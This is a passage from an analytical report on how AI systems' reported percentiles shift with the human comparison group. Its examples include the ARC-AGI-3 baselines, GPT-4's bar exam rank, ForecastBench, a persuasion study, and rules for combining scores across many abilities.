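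A percentile definition should specify how many attempts the system gets, how it chooses among them, and whether its average or best result counts. The average of many single runs is the natural counterpart to testing each person once. If the definition lets the system use the answer key to pick its best result, it should let people do the same.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its ten players

Each environment in ARC-AGI-3 is a small puzzle game with several levels and no instructions. To set a human standard, the ARC Prize Foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115–140 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game and had not seen it before. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only the games that at least two people finished.

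The Foundation then measured how many actions people needed to complete each level. An AI system gets full marks for a level if it uses no more actions than the baseline player. Otherwise, its score is the square of the baseline player's action count divided by its own. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it gets 25%.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Foundation has since switched to the median player for each level, which it considers more typical of human play. In at least one level, an early blind choice could prevent players from finishing in the fewest moves, so a baseline close to the best run rewarded people who had guessed correctly. Switching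 to the median, along with slightly raising the limit on the score for each level, increased both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

The new baseline in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, however, is the median of only the people who completed the level, not of everyone who played. When an even number finish, the paper uses the slower of the two middle players, so third place is the baseline whether four or five people finish. The table shows where the baseline player ranks among all ten players, counting those who failed the level as worse.

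| People who completed the level, out of ten | Baseline player | Percentile among all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd | 80th |
| 4 | 3rd | 70th |
| 6 | 4th | 60th |
| 8 | 5th | 50th |
| 10 | 6th | 40th |

The standard therefore gets tougher on harder levels, which also count for more in the score. In a game called sp80, at least ten of the 12 players completed the first level, so that level's baseline is near the middle of the group. Only two completed the sixth and last level, where the baseline player did better than ten of the 12.

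An AI system can score poorly and still outperform most of the people who played. Suppose five of ten people complete a level, using 12, 17, 20, 31 and 60 actions, and the baseline is 20. A system that takes 35 actions scores only 33%, but it has beaten the slowest finisher and the five who gave up, which puts it at the 60th percentile of the ten.

The Foundation describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, in the sense that at least two people finished every game, but a typical person may not finish a typical game. ARC Prize has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones it uses for official scores. Players finished the game in only 145 of those attempts (42%). In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

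momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, makes a similar criticism on a discussion forum. The post calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking" and guesses, from the published graphs, that the average person would score 40–80%. The criticism of the baseline is fair, because leaving out the people who failed does raise it. But it doesn't explain the first AI results. The Foundation stopped a run when it had used five times the baseline number of actions, so any completed level earned at least 4% of its marks. A model with a total below 1% must therefore have completed levels worth less than a quarter of all the marks, for example only the first two levels of every five-level game. It would probably have looked weak against the average player as well.

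Ten people are also too few to place the baseline precisely among the public. If the baseline player is the third-best of ten randomly chosen people, their true percentile could be anywhere from about the 44th to the 93rd. For any one game, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is above the 90th percentile. If the Foundation had drawn ten people at random for each game, about 19 of the 55 games in each private set would have no such player. Beating all ten players on a game is evidence only that an AI system is at or above roughly the 74th percentile for that game.

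Averaging over many games reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad group of players, but it can't remove the effect of leaving out players who failed a level. It also doesn't produce a percentile for overall ability, because different people played different games.

A small panel still made sense for the Foundation's purpose of finding tasks that people can learn without training and AI cannot. The researchers tried out 414 candidate games and recorded 2,893 attempts. Recruiting 299 people for each game would have required almost 124,000 people. The researchers also tested people three times a week so that designers could quickly revise games that were too hard. Two successes among ten players show that ordinary people can finish a game, although the share of the public who could do so might be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

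ARC Prize also says that the median player reflects typical proficient performance and keeps the standard close to real play. Because the baseline reflects proficient players, it can support the claim that a system learns new games about as efficiently as a person who succeeds at them on the first try. It doesn't show that the system is at the 50th percentile of the public, still less at the 90th.

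The latest result has the same limits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra passed the benchmark's own standard, but the figure would be the same whether it narrowly beat the median player or beat everyone. A tester who wanted a percentile could compare Astra's moves with the 342 published human attempts. This would work only for the public games, which a model's developers may have seen before the test.

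## How the same AI score ranks against different groups of people

Some published percentiles for AI systems change a great deal when the comparison group changes. The best-documented example is GPT-4's result on the American bar exam. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and current systems are far stronger, so the result no longer shows how capable AI is. It is still useful because we have estimates of how the same score ranks in four groups of candidates.

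### The claim about GPT-4 and the bar exam

Most American states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many use the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer written exercises, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. Each state sets its own pass mark, usually between 260 and 270.

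OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam (158 for multiple choice and 140 for written work), around the top 10% of test takers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), who ran the test, give the total as 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, which is also a comfortable pass.

The percentile is much less certain. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for total scores. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no source for the figure in OpenAI's technical report, but he found a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues that used a chart from a recent exam to place GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the benchmark was the Illinois exam of February 2019. Illinois published percentiles for its own, similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam that July.

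### Why February candidates score lower

Candidates can take the bar exam in July or February, and many who fail in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates.

On the Illinois charts that Martínez used, the median score was about 264 for February candidates and about 282 for July candidates. GPT-4's score of 298 ranks at about the 89th percentile of February candidates but only about the 68th percentile of July candidates.

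Even the July group includes people who have failed before. Nationally, about 23% of July candidates are repeaters, and they score 16 points lower than first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank in two more groups, first-time candidates and people who passed.

### How Martínez estimated the other two groups

No published table covers the total scores of first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed these scores follow a normal curve. He then needed only their average and standard deviation.

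According to official data, first-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to have about the same average, so the average total is about 287.6.

He worked out the standard deviation from a pass rate. If we know the average and what share of candidates fall below the pass mark, only one normal curve fits:

σ = (x − μ)/z,

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the average, and z the number of standard deviations from the average at which that share of a normal curve lies below. Martínez used the pass mark and pass rate in New York, which has the most candidates. For example, if 27% of candidates score below New York's pass mark of 266, z is −0.61 and the standard deviation is about 35 points. His published percentiles imply a figure close to that.

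GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.

Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, to leave only the people who passed. On his curve, 69% of first-time candidates pass. The 38% who outscore GPT-4 all pass, so they make up 38/69, or 55%, of those who pass. GPT-4 is therefore at the 45th percentile of people who passed. This calculation is the reverse of the conversion formula for skilled adults. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the rank its table assigns to a score of 300. GPT-4 is just below the median on either figure.

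| Comparison group | Total (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written work (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 89th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

If a definition requires the 50th percentile, GPT-4's total is high enough against the first three groups but too low against people who passed. If the definition requires the 90th, GPT-4's total is too low against all four. Even on the February chart, the 90th percentile is 300, two points above GPT-4's score.

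On the multiple-choice half of the exam, GPT-4 scores above the median of every group and reaches the 90th percentile of February candidates. On the written half, which Martínez considers closer to what lawyers do, it scores above the median of February candidates only.

### How reliable the estimates are

The 15th percentile for written work is probably a little too low. Martínez assumed that everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half failed the exam, but strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. He concedes that the assumption is implausible. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, his curves put GPT-4's written work at about the 20th percentile of people who passed.

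The score of 140 is itself uncertain. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers that state examiners published. Official graders have a detailed marking guide, receive training, and practise on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz et al. acknowledge they couldn't replicate this process, but say they marked conservatively and that colleagues who checked samples gave the same marks or higher ones.

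A modest marking error would greatly change GPT-4's rank but hardly affect whether it passed. If its written work deserved nine points fewer, that part of the exam would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. GPT-4's total would be 289, which is still a pass but only about the 52nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 29th of people who passed.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost exactly the original accuracy. He then tried a bare request to answer each question, and a fuller prompt with worked examples.

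| Prompt | Correct answers | July candidates | First-time candidates | People who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 70.9% | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| Fuller prompt with examples | 79.5% | 95th | 87th | 82nd |

With the fuller prompt, GPT-4 would meet a 90th-percentile requirement for multiple choice against July candidates but not against first-time candidates.

### What the original researchers replied

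Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic.

This doesn't answer the main objection. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, so both charts predate the pandemic. A later decline in students' scores therefore can't explain the gap of about 20 points between them. The gap comes from differences in who sits the exam in each month. The main text of the final paper, published in April 2024, compares GPT-4 with the pass marks and with average candidates but doesn't give a percentile for its total score.

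Two institutions where Katz worked also announced different ranks for the same result. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper* put GPT-4 in the top 15% of test takers, while Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* put it at the 90th percentile. Both announcements describe a score of 75% against an average of 68% as results on the bar exam, but those figures are for the multiple-choice half.

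The right comparison group depends on the claim. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-time candidates were the most accurate comparison. If the aim was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, he favoured people who passed. But people who have just passed aren't a sample of practising lawyers. Most have recently spent months revising, and they had little reason to aim above the pass mark. The 45th percentile is GPT-4's rank among people who passed, and nobody has measured how the same score would rank among lawyers with ten years of experience.

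### Crowdworkers and top candidates on MMLU

A benchmark can also come with two human scores, and an AI that falls between them does better than one and worse than the other. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced MMLU in 2020 as a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the scores of 95th-percentile candidates on the real exams behind the questions where they had them and educated guesses where they didn't.

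In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, which was higher than ordinary people's score but less than half of the experts' score.

Neither figure gives the model's percentile. The crowdworkers' average doesn't show how many of them scored below the model's 43.9%. The expert figure combines the scores of top candidates on separate exams, and few people who excel on a medical licensing exam would do equally well in law. A system could therefore score below 89.8% overall and still outscore nearly any individual who took the whole test.

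### Public forecasters and superforecasters

A more recent example is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Each system gets a Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The Institute compares the systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

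In 2024, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The best model at that time, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, which was better than the public's but worse than the superforecasters' 0.081.

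The second result has since changed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for information and combines the forecasts of several models, also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

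Matching the accuracy of a group's median forecast is harder than matching that of its median member. The median forecast is the middle answer to each question, so different people's mistakes can cancel out. Suppose three events all happen, and three people each give one event a 20% chance, another 70% and another 80%, with each event getting one forecast of each kind. Each person has a Brier score of 0.26, but the median forecast is 70% for every event and has a Brier score of only 0.09. A system that scores the same as the superforecasters' median forecast is therefore probably more accurate than most individual superforecasters on these questions.

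The age of the comparison is a larger problem. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the latest models answered none of the questions in the initial sample. The Institute therefore adjusts the scores for estimated question difficulty, but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

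The superforecasters' score can also change without any new forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave their Brier score on market questions in April as about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI system. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a 100-point scale with the formula

(1 − √Brier) × 100,

which makes those scores about 80 and 76. By August, the published figure for the superforecasters was 75.6, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data. Revised estimates of difficulty may explain the drop. The AI systems' scores go through the same adjustment, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change in ranking came from better AI.

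*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, raises two more objections. First, the superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which earlier research found to be more accurate. Second, AI systems may be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that copies prices benefits from the skill of the people who set them, so its rank is weak evidence of its own judgment.

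Results on Metaculus, a forecasting website, are less favourable to AI. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that in the Metaculus standings as of May 2026, general-purpose models were close to the combined forecast of the site's users but far below its professional forecasters. Those standings leave out systems built specially for forecasting, such as the one that leads ForecastBench.

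The Metaculus Cup, a contest on the same site, shows how much casual entrants can raise a bot's percentile. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives one bot's rank among all entrants and among the most active forecasters.

| Contest | Rank among all entrants | Percentile | Rank among high-participation forecasters | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 93rd | 37th of 51 | 27th |
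| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 96th | 23rd of 42 | 45th |

The bot has the same rank in both pools, so everyone who beat it was a high-participation forecaster. In the summer contest, it beat only 14 of the 51 high-participation forecasters but all 500 of the others. It would meet a 90th-percentile requirement among all entrants but fall below the median among high-participation ones.

### A perfect score at the 2026 mathematics olympiad

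At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, and two companies claim perfect scores for their AI systems. If the claims are right, each system outscored 659 contestants and tied with seven. That puts each system at the 98.9th percentile if ties don't count and the 99.5th if each tie counts as half a win. Whether the systems reach the 99th percentile depends on the rule for ties, but they pass the 50th and 90th under either rule.

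Olympiad contestants are not typical even of pupils who are good at mathematics, because each country selects a team of at most six. Suppose a country chooses its team from 60,000 pupils who enter a first-round contest, and the selection works perfectly. The weakest team member is then at the 99.99th percentile of those pupils but might still finish near the bottom of the olympiad. An AI system with the same score would then rank low among the contestants but above nearly every pupil in the country.

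The claims about perfect scores are strong because a system that outscores 98.9% of national teams would do at least as well against any broader group of pupils on the same problems. This doesn't show that the system would outperform professional mathematicians in research, where problems can take months and may have no known solution.

### Average and highly creative people

*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, in which participants name ten words that are as different from one another as possible and a computer scores how far apart the words are in meaning. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead.

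The models scored below the average of the top half, so they could still have ranked within that half. On a normal curve, that average is at the 79th percentile of everyone, and the average of the top tenth is at the 96th. GPT-4 could therefore have been anywhere from just above the 50th percentile to just below the 79th. The result supports the claim that GPT-4 reached the median of these participants, but rules out the 90th percentile.

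The task also measures only a small part of creativity. Someone who can list ten unrelated words may not be able to write a good story, and the people in the top tenth on this test aren't necessarily novelists or designers. A claim about creative professionals would need a sample of them, like the artists whose pictures outscored the image generator's in the study by Rondini and colleagues.

### Persuasion, where the verdict holds

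Sometimes an AI system stays ahead however strong the comparison group becomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

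The researchers recruited increasingly skilled persuaders, starting with ordinary online workers. They then held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top 10%. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

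| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

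The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment, while its leads over the other groups come from a pooled analysis. In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

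The result holds because the persuaders differed little in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, after removing the effects of luck, the standard deviation between people within a group was about 0.7 points. AI led the elite debaters by more than six times that. But GPT-4's bar exam total was only 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-time candidate's, so removing the weaker candidates put it below the median.

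No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than AI. Because the samples are small, beating all 56 debaters only supports placing AI at about the 95th percentile of such debaters, and beating all 19 canvassers only supports placing it at about the 85th percentile of canvassers.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI would therefore count as more persuasive than elite debaters under a definition that lets each side work in its own way, but as tied with them if the definition requires equal speed and length.

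AI's lead also depends on when the effects are measured. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI only 1.5 points ahead. In a follow-up of the donation experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. All the conversations were by text and between strangers, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a canvasser at the door or a friend.

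### The cases side by side

The verdicts below are for a requirement to match the typical member of the group, or its combined forecast on ForecastBench.

| Case | Population | Rank or result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, bar exam total (2023) | February candidates | About 89th percentile | Pass |
| | July candidates | 68th percentile | Pass |
| | First-time candidates | 62nd percentile | Pass |
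| | People who passed | 45th percentile | Fail |
| GPT-3, MMLU (2020) | Crowdworkers | 43.9%, against an average of 34.5% | Pass |
| | Estimated 95th-percentile candidates | 43.9%, against 89.8% | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, ForecastBench (October 2025) | Public | Above the median forecast | Pass |
| | Superforecasters tested in 2024 | Below the median forecast | Fail |
| Cassi AI, ForecastBench (July 2026) | Superforecasters tested in 2024 | No significant difference | Probable pass |
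| One bot, Metaculus Cup (Fall 2025) | All entrants | 96th percentile | Pass |
| | High-participation forecasters | 45th percentile | Fail |
| Two systems, mathematics olympiad (2026) | Contestants | 98.9th percentile, if the claims are right | Pass |
| GPT-4, naming unrelated words | All participants | Above average | Pass |
| | More creative half | Below that half's average | Fail |
| AI models, persuasion by text (2025–2026) | Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points ahead | Pass |
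| | Elite debaters | 4.6 points ahead | Pass |
| | Professional canvassers | 5.9 points ahead | Pass |

### Checking a published percentile

Four questions will catch most of the problems in these cases.

1. Who was in the pool? Look for the number of people and a description of them, and check that they took the same test as the AI system. If the source says only "test takers" or "humans", treat the percentile as unverified. Check also that it refers to the whole test, since the figures in the two bar exam announcements came from one half.
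2. How were they selected? Find out whether people had failed before, won a place through earlier rounds, or entered without seriously taking part. Then recalculate the rank without the weakest or least active group, as with the Metaculus bot. If the data aren't available, work out how large that group would have to be to change the verdict.
3. When were they tested? Check the year and, for an exam, the month. If the people answered earlier questions than the AI system did, look for the method that links the two sets and for any warning about its accuracy.
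4. Where did the conversion table come from? Trace the percentile to the chart or dataset that turned the score into a rank, and look up the score yourself. If someone estimated the table, as Martínez did, check the assumed average, spread and shape. If you can't find a table at all, report the raw score and leave out the percentile.

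## Combining percentiles from many tasks into one verdict

A bar exam or a programming contest produces one score, which a tester can rank against one group of people. AGI covers many kinds of task, so a definition of it also needs an aggregation rule to combine the results into one verdict. A system that does well on some tasks and poorly on others can rate below DeepMind's Competent level under one rule and Exceptional under another.

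### Why few people are above the median at everything

Suppose a test measures ten abilities, and people's scores on each are unrelated to their scores on the others. Half of people score at or above the median on the first ability, half of those also score at or above the median on the second, and so on. Only 1 person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, scores at or above the median on all ten.

Burnell and colleagues note that the faculties in DeepMind's 2026 framework interact and build on one another, so someone who is good at one is probably good at others. If every pair of the ten faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed normal curves, 1 person in 11 would score at or above the median on all ten.

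That figure follows from treating each score as the sum of two parts. At a correlation of 0.5, one part is shared by all ten abilities, the other is specific to one ability, and the two are equally variable. A person is above the median on everything if the negative of the shared part is smaller than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance is 1 in 11.

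| Percentile required on all ten abilities | Share of people if abilities are independent | Share of people if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 90th | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 620 |
| 99th | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 106,000 |

If abilities on ten tasks were independent, we wouldn't expect to find even one person on Earth at or above the 90th percentile on all of them. Someone who is at the median on everything is also much rarer than someone who is at the median overall, who does better than most people at some things and worse at others.

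A system above the median on all ten faculties beats at least half of the sample on each one, but the people it beats differ from one faculty to another. Burnell and colleagues' statement that such a system matches at least half of the sample is therefore true only of each faculty separately. If the system is just above every median and scores on the faculties correlate at 0.5, ten in 11 people are better than it on at least one faculty. To match or beat the same half of the sample on all ten, it would have to be at about the 86th percentile on each, or the 93rd if the faculties were independent.

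Most people would also fall below the median on at least one faculty, which the framework counts as a significant weakness in an AI system.

A panel's combined results can hide how rare it is for one person to do well on every task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an annual AI competition, describes two people who scored 97% and 98% on the puzzles of an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Together, they solved every puzzle. The gap between panel and individual results is probably much larger on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize describes as 100% solvable by humans after testing 458 people. Only two of the 14 people who played the hardest public game finished it, so perhaps one person in seven, at most, could finish all 25 public games. If success on one game were unrelated to success on the others, the completion rates would imply that about one person in 5 billion could finish them all.

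### The main aggregation rules

A definition can require a system to reach the threshold on most tasks, a fixed share of them, or all of them. It can also average the results or count only the system's weakest ability. The table shows how many people would meet each rule, with ten abilities and the median as the threshold.

| Rule | Independent abilities | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
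| Most abilities (at least six) | 38% | 45% |
| 80% of abilities | 5% | 27% |
| 90% of abilities | 1% | 18% |
| Every ability, or the weakest ability | 0.1% | 9% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |

Requiring a system to pass "most tasks" allows for some weaknesses, but the result depends on how the tester divides up the work. If 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks involve programming, a system can pass by programming well, even if it fails every other task. Requiring a fixed share of tasks has the same problem, although it specifies how many tasks are enough. The Forecasting Research Institute combines a fixed share, 90% of tasks, with a requirement that covers every occupation.

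Requiring a system to reach the threshold on every ability suits a claim that it has no serious gaps. Judging it by its weakest ability gives the same verdict and also gives a number that can show progress. Both methods are sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on all ten abilities, and a tester measures each against a separate sample of 100 people, with a typical error of 5 points. There is an 82% chance that at least one result will fall below the median.

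An average is much less sensitive to one unlucky result, but it can hide a severe weakness. For example, GPT-5 scored 57% overall under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage.

Capping each score can limit how much strong results make up for weak ones. ARC Prize raised its cap from 100% to 115% per level so that one slow level would no longer pull down the total of an otherwise efficient performance. If five levels counted equally, four scores of 115% and one of 40% would average 100%. ARC Prize still describes a total of 100% as median efficiency or better on every level, but that is no longer guaranteed, because fast levels can offset a slow one.

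### Why DeepMind has not fixed the share of tasks

Morris and colleagues require a system to reach the threshold on "most" tasks. They expect the right share to be very high but probably not 100%, because a system with broad but imperfect abilities would still have a large impact, and because people are generally intelligent without performing consistently on every possible task. They consider the exact share an open research question, along with whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required.

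Their tests for passing and failing can also conflict. A system passes if it succeeds on the majority of a benchmark, including tasks that testers add later. But to show that it hasn't reached a level, someone only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes 95 of 100 tasks and fails the other five, which are everyday tasks, would meet both conditions. A list of compulsory tasks would resolve the conflict.

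The 2026 framework reports a profile over the ten faculties instead of combining them into one verdict. But Burnell and colleagues still have to combine the tasks within each faculty, either by simple aggregation or with a statistical model that estimates ability. Planning and inhibition both belong to executive functions, so a system that plans very well but can't suppress a habitual response could get an ordinary score for that faculty.

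### One uneven profile under every rule

Suppose a system has these percentiles in a single sample of adults:

| Faculty | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Memory | 99th |
| Generation | 97th |
| Reasoning | 95th |
| Problem solving | 93rd |
| Perception | 92nd |
| Social cognition | 91st |
| Executive functions | 70th |
| Attention | 62nd |
| Metacognition | 45th |
| Learning | 20th |

The next table applies each rule with the thresholds from Levels of AGI, which are the 50th percentile for Competent, the 90th for Expert and the 99th for Exceptional.

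| Rule | Deciding figure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Most faculties (at least six) | 91st, the sixth highest | Expert |
| 80% of faculties | 62nd, the eighth highest | Competent |
| 90% of faculties | 45th, the ninth highest | Below Competent |
| Every faculty, or the weakest | 20th | Below Competent |
| Average of the ten percentiles | 76th | Competent |
| Average score, ranked among people's average scores, with correlations of 0.5 | 91st | Expert |
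| Average score, ranked among people's average scores, with independent faculties | 99.9th | Exceptional |

The last three rows are all averages, yet they give three different levels. The simplest is the average of the ten percentiles, but the result of 76 doesn't mean that the system beats 76% of people. To find the percentage it beats, a tester has to work out each person's average score and compare the system's average with those scores.

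People's averages lie closer together than their scores on one test, because strong and weak results partly cancel out. If k scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k].

The average of ten standardized scores has a standard deviation of 0.74 when the correlation between tasks, ρ, is 0.5, and 0.32 when ρ is 0. On a normal curve, the system's ten scores average 0.99 standard deviations above the mean for a single task. Relative to the spread of people's ten-task averages, that is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean when ρ is 0.5 (the 91st percentile) and 3.14 when ρ is 0 (the 99.9th percentile).

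A similar adjustment changes the verdict on the system's weakest faculty, learning. It is only at the 20th percentile, but most people's weakest faculty is lower still. About 62% of people have at least one faculty below the 20th percentile if the correlations between faculties are 0.5, and 89% do if the faculties are independent.

A definition meant to describe a percentile of people overall should apply its rule for combining scores to each person in the sample, then rank the system's result among theirs. This requires the same people to take every test, which is expensive. Burnell and colleagues already want a score for each person on each faculty, so their protocol could supply the data.

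### When each task has its own population

Levels of AGI compares AI with translators on translation and with bookkeepers on bookkeeping. Suppose a definition covers five skills, each of which 2% of people have, and that having one is unrelated to having another. Only about 26 of the world's 8 billion people would have all five. If how well they performed in one skill were also unrelated to how well they performed in the others, 1 in 32 of them would be at or above the median in all five, which is less than one person.

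A system that meets this standard is equivalent to a committee with a median translator, a median bookkeeper and a median specialist for each of the other skills, not to the median member of any single group. That is a reasonable comparison for the workforce, because employers also hire specialists, but a poor one for a typical person's general intelligence, because a typical person would fail most of the tests.

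A clearer verdict reports the result as it stands, for example "at or above the median of practitioners in 41 of the 50 skills tested". Ranking the system among people's combined results doesn't help here, because hardly anyone has all the skills.

### What DeepMind's hackathon produced

Applying any of these rules to a real system requires human scores on many tasks. The Kaggle hackathon that Burnell and colleagues launched in March 2026 was a chance to collect some. It offered two $10,000 prizes for each of the five abilities it covered and four grand prizes of $25,000, with results due on 1 June.

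The makers of two winning entries have described their work, and neither account includes a distribution of human scores. GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the grand prizes, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). It measures whether a model can detect its own uncertainty and then decline to answer. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but the company's announcement mentions no human participants.

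The other entry, Turn Bench, won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes its two sets of simple strategy games, where the goal or the rules can change partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It acknowledged the mistake but kept building. Five people tried the harder set of games and found them quite trivial. This suggests the games expose a real weakness in some models, but five people are too few to show where a better model would rank among humans.

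These are only two of the 14 prizes, so another winner may have collected a proper human sample. Some entries don't need one for their own purposes. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that asks models to schedule employees' shifts and compares each schedule with the best possible one, which a computer can calculate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 out of 100 on the small problems but 53.8 on the large ones. This result is criterion-referenced, so a score of 53.8 could be far above or below what a typical person would achieve on a problem with thousands of slots to fill.

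### Which faculties have human scores

Burnell and colleagues asked for scores from a representative sample of educated adults tested across a whole faculty, but no published set of human scores seems to meet that standard. Six of the ten faculties have narrower sets of scores, and the table lists one for each.

| Faculty | Task with human scores | People | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | ARC-AGI-3's public games | Mostly 10–15 per game | No percentile |
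| Memory | American bar exam, for legal knowledge | Bar candidates | GPT-4 (2023), 45th–89th percentile |
| Reasoning | ICAR reasoning tests | Nearly 97,000, mostly students | No percentile for a current system |
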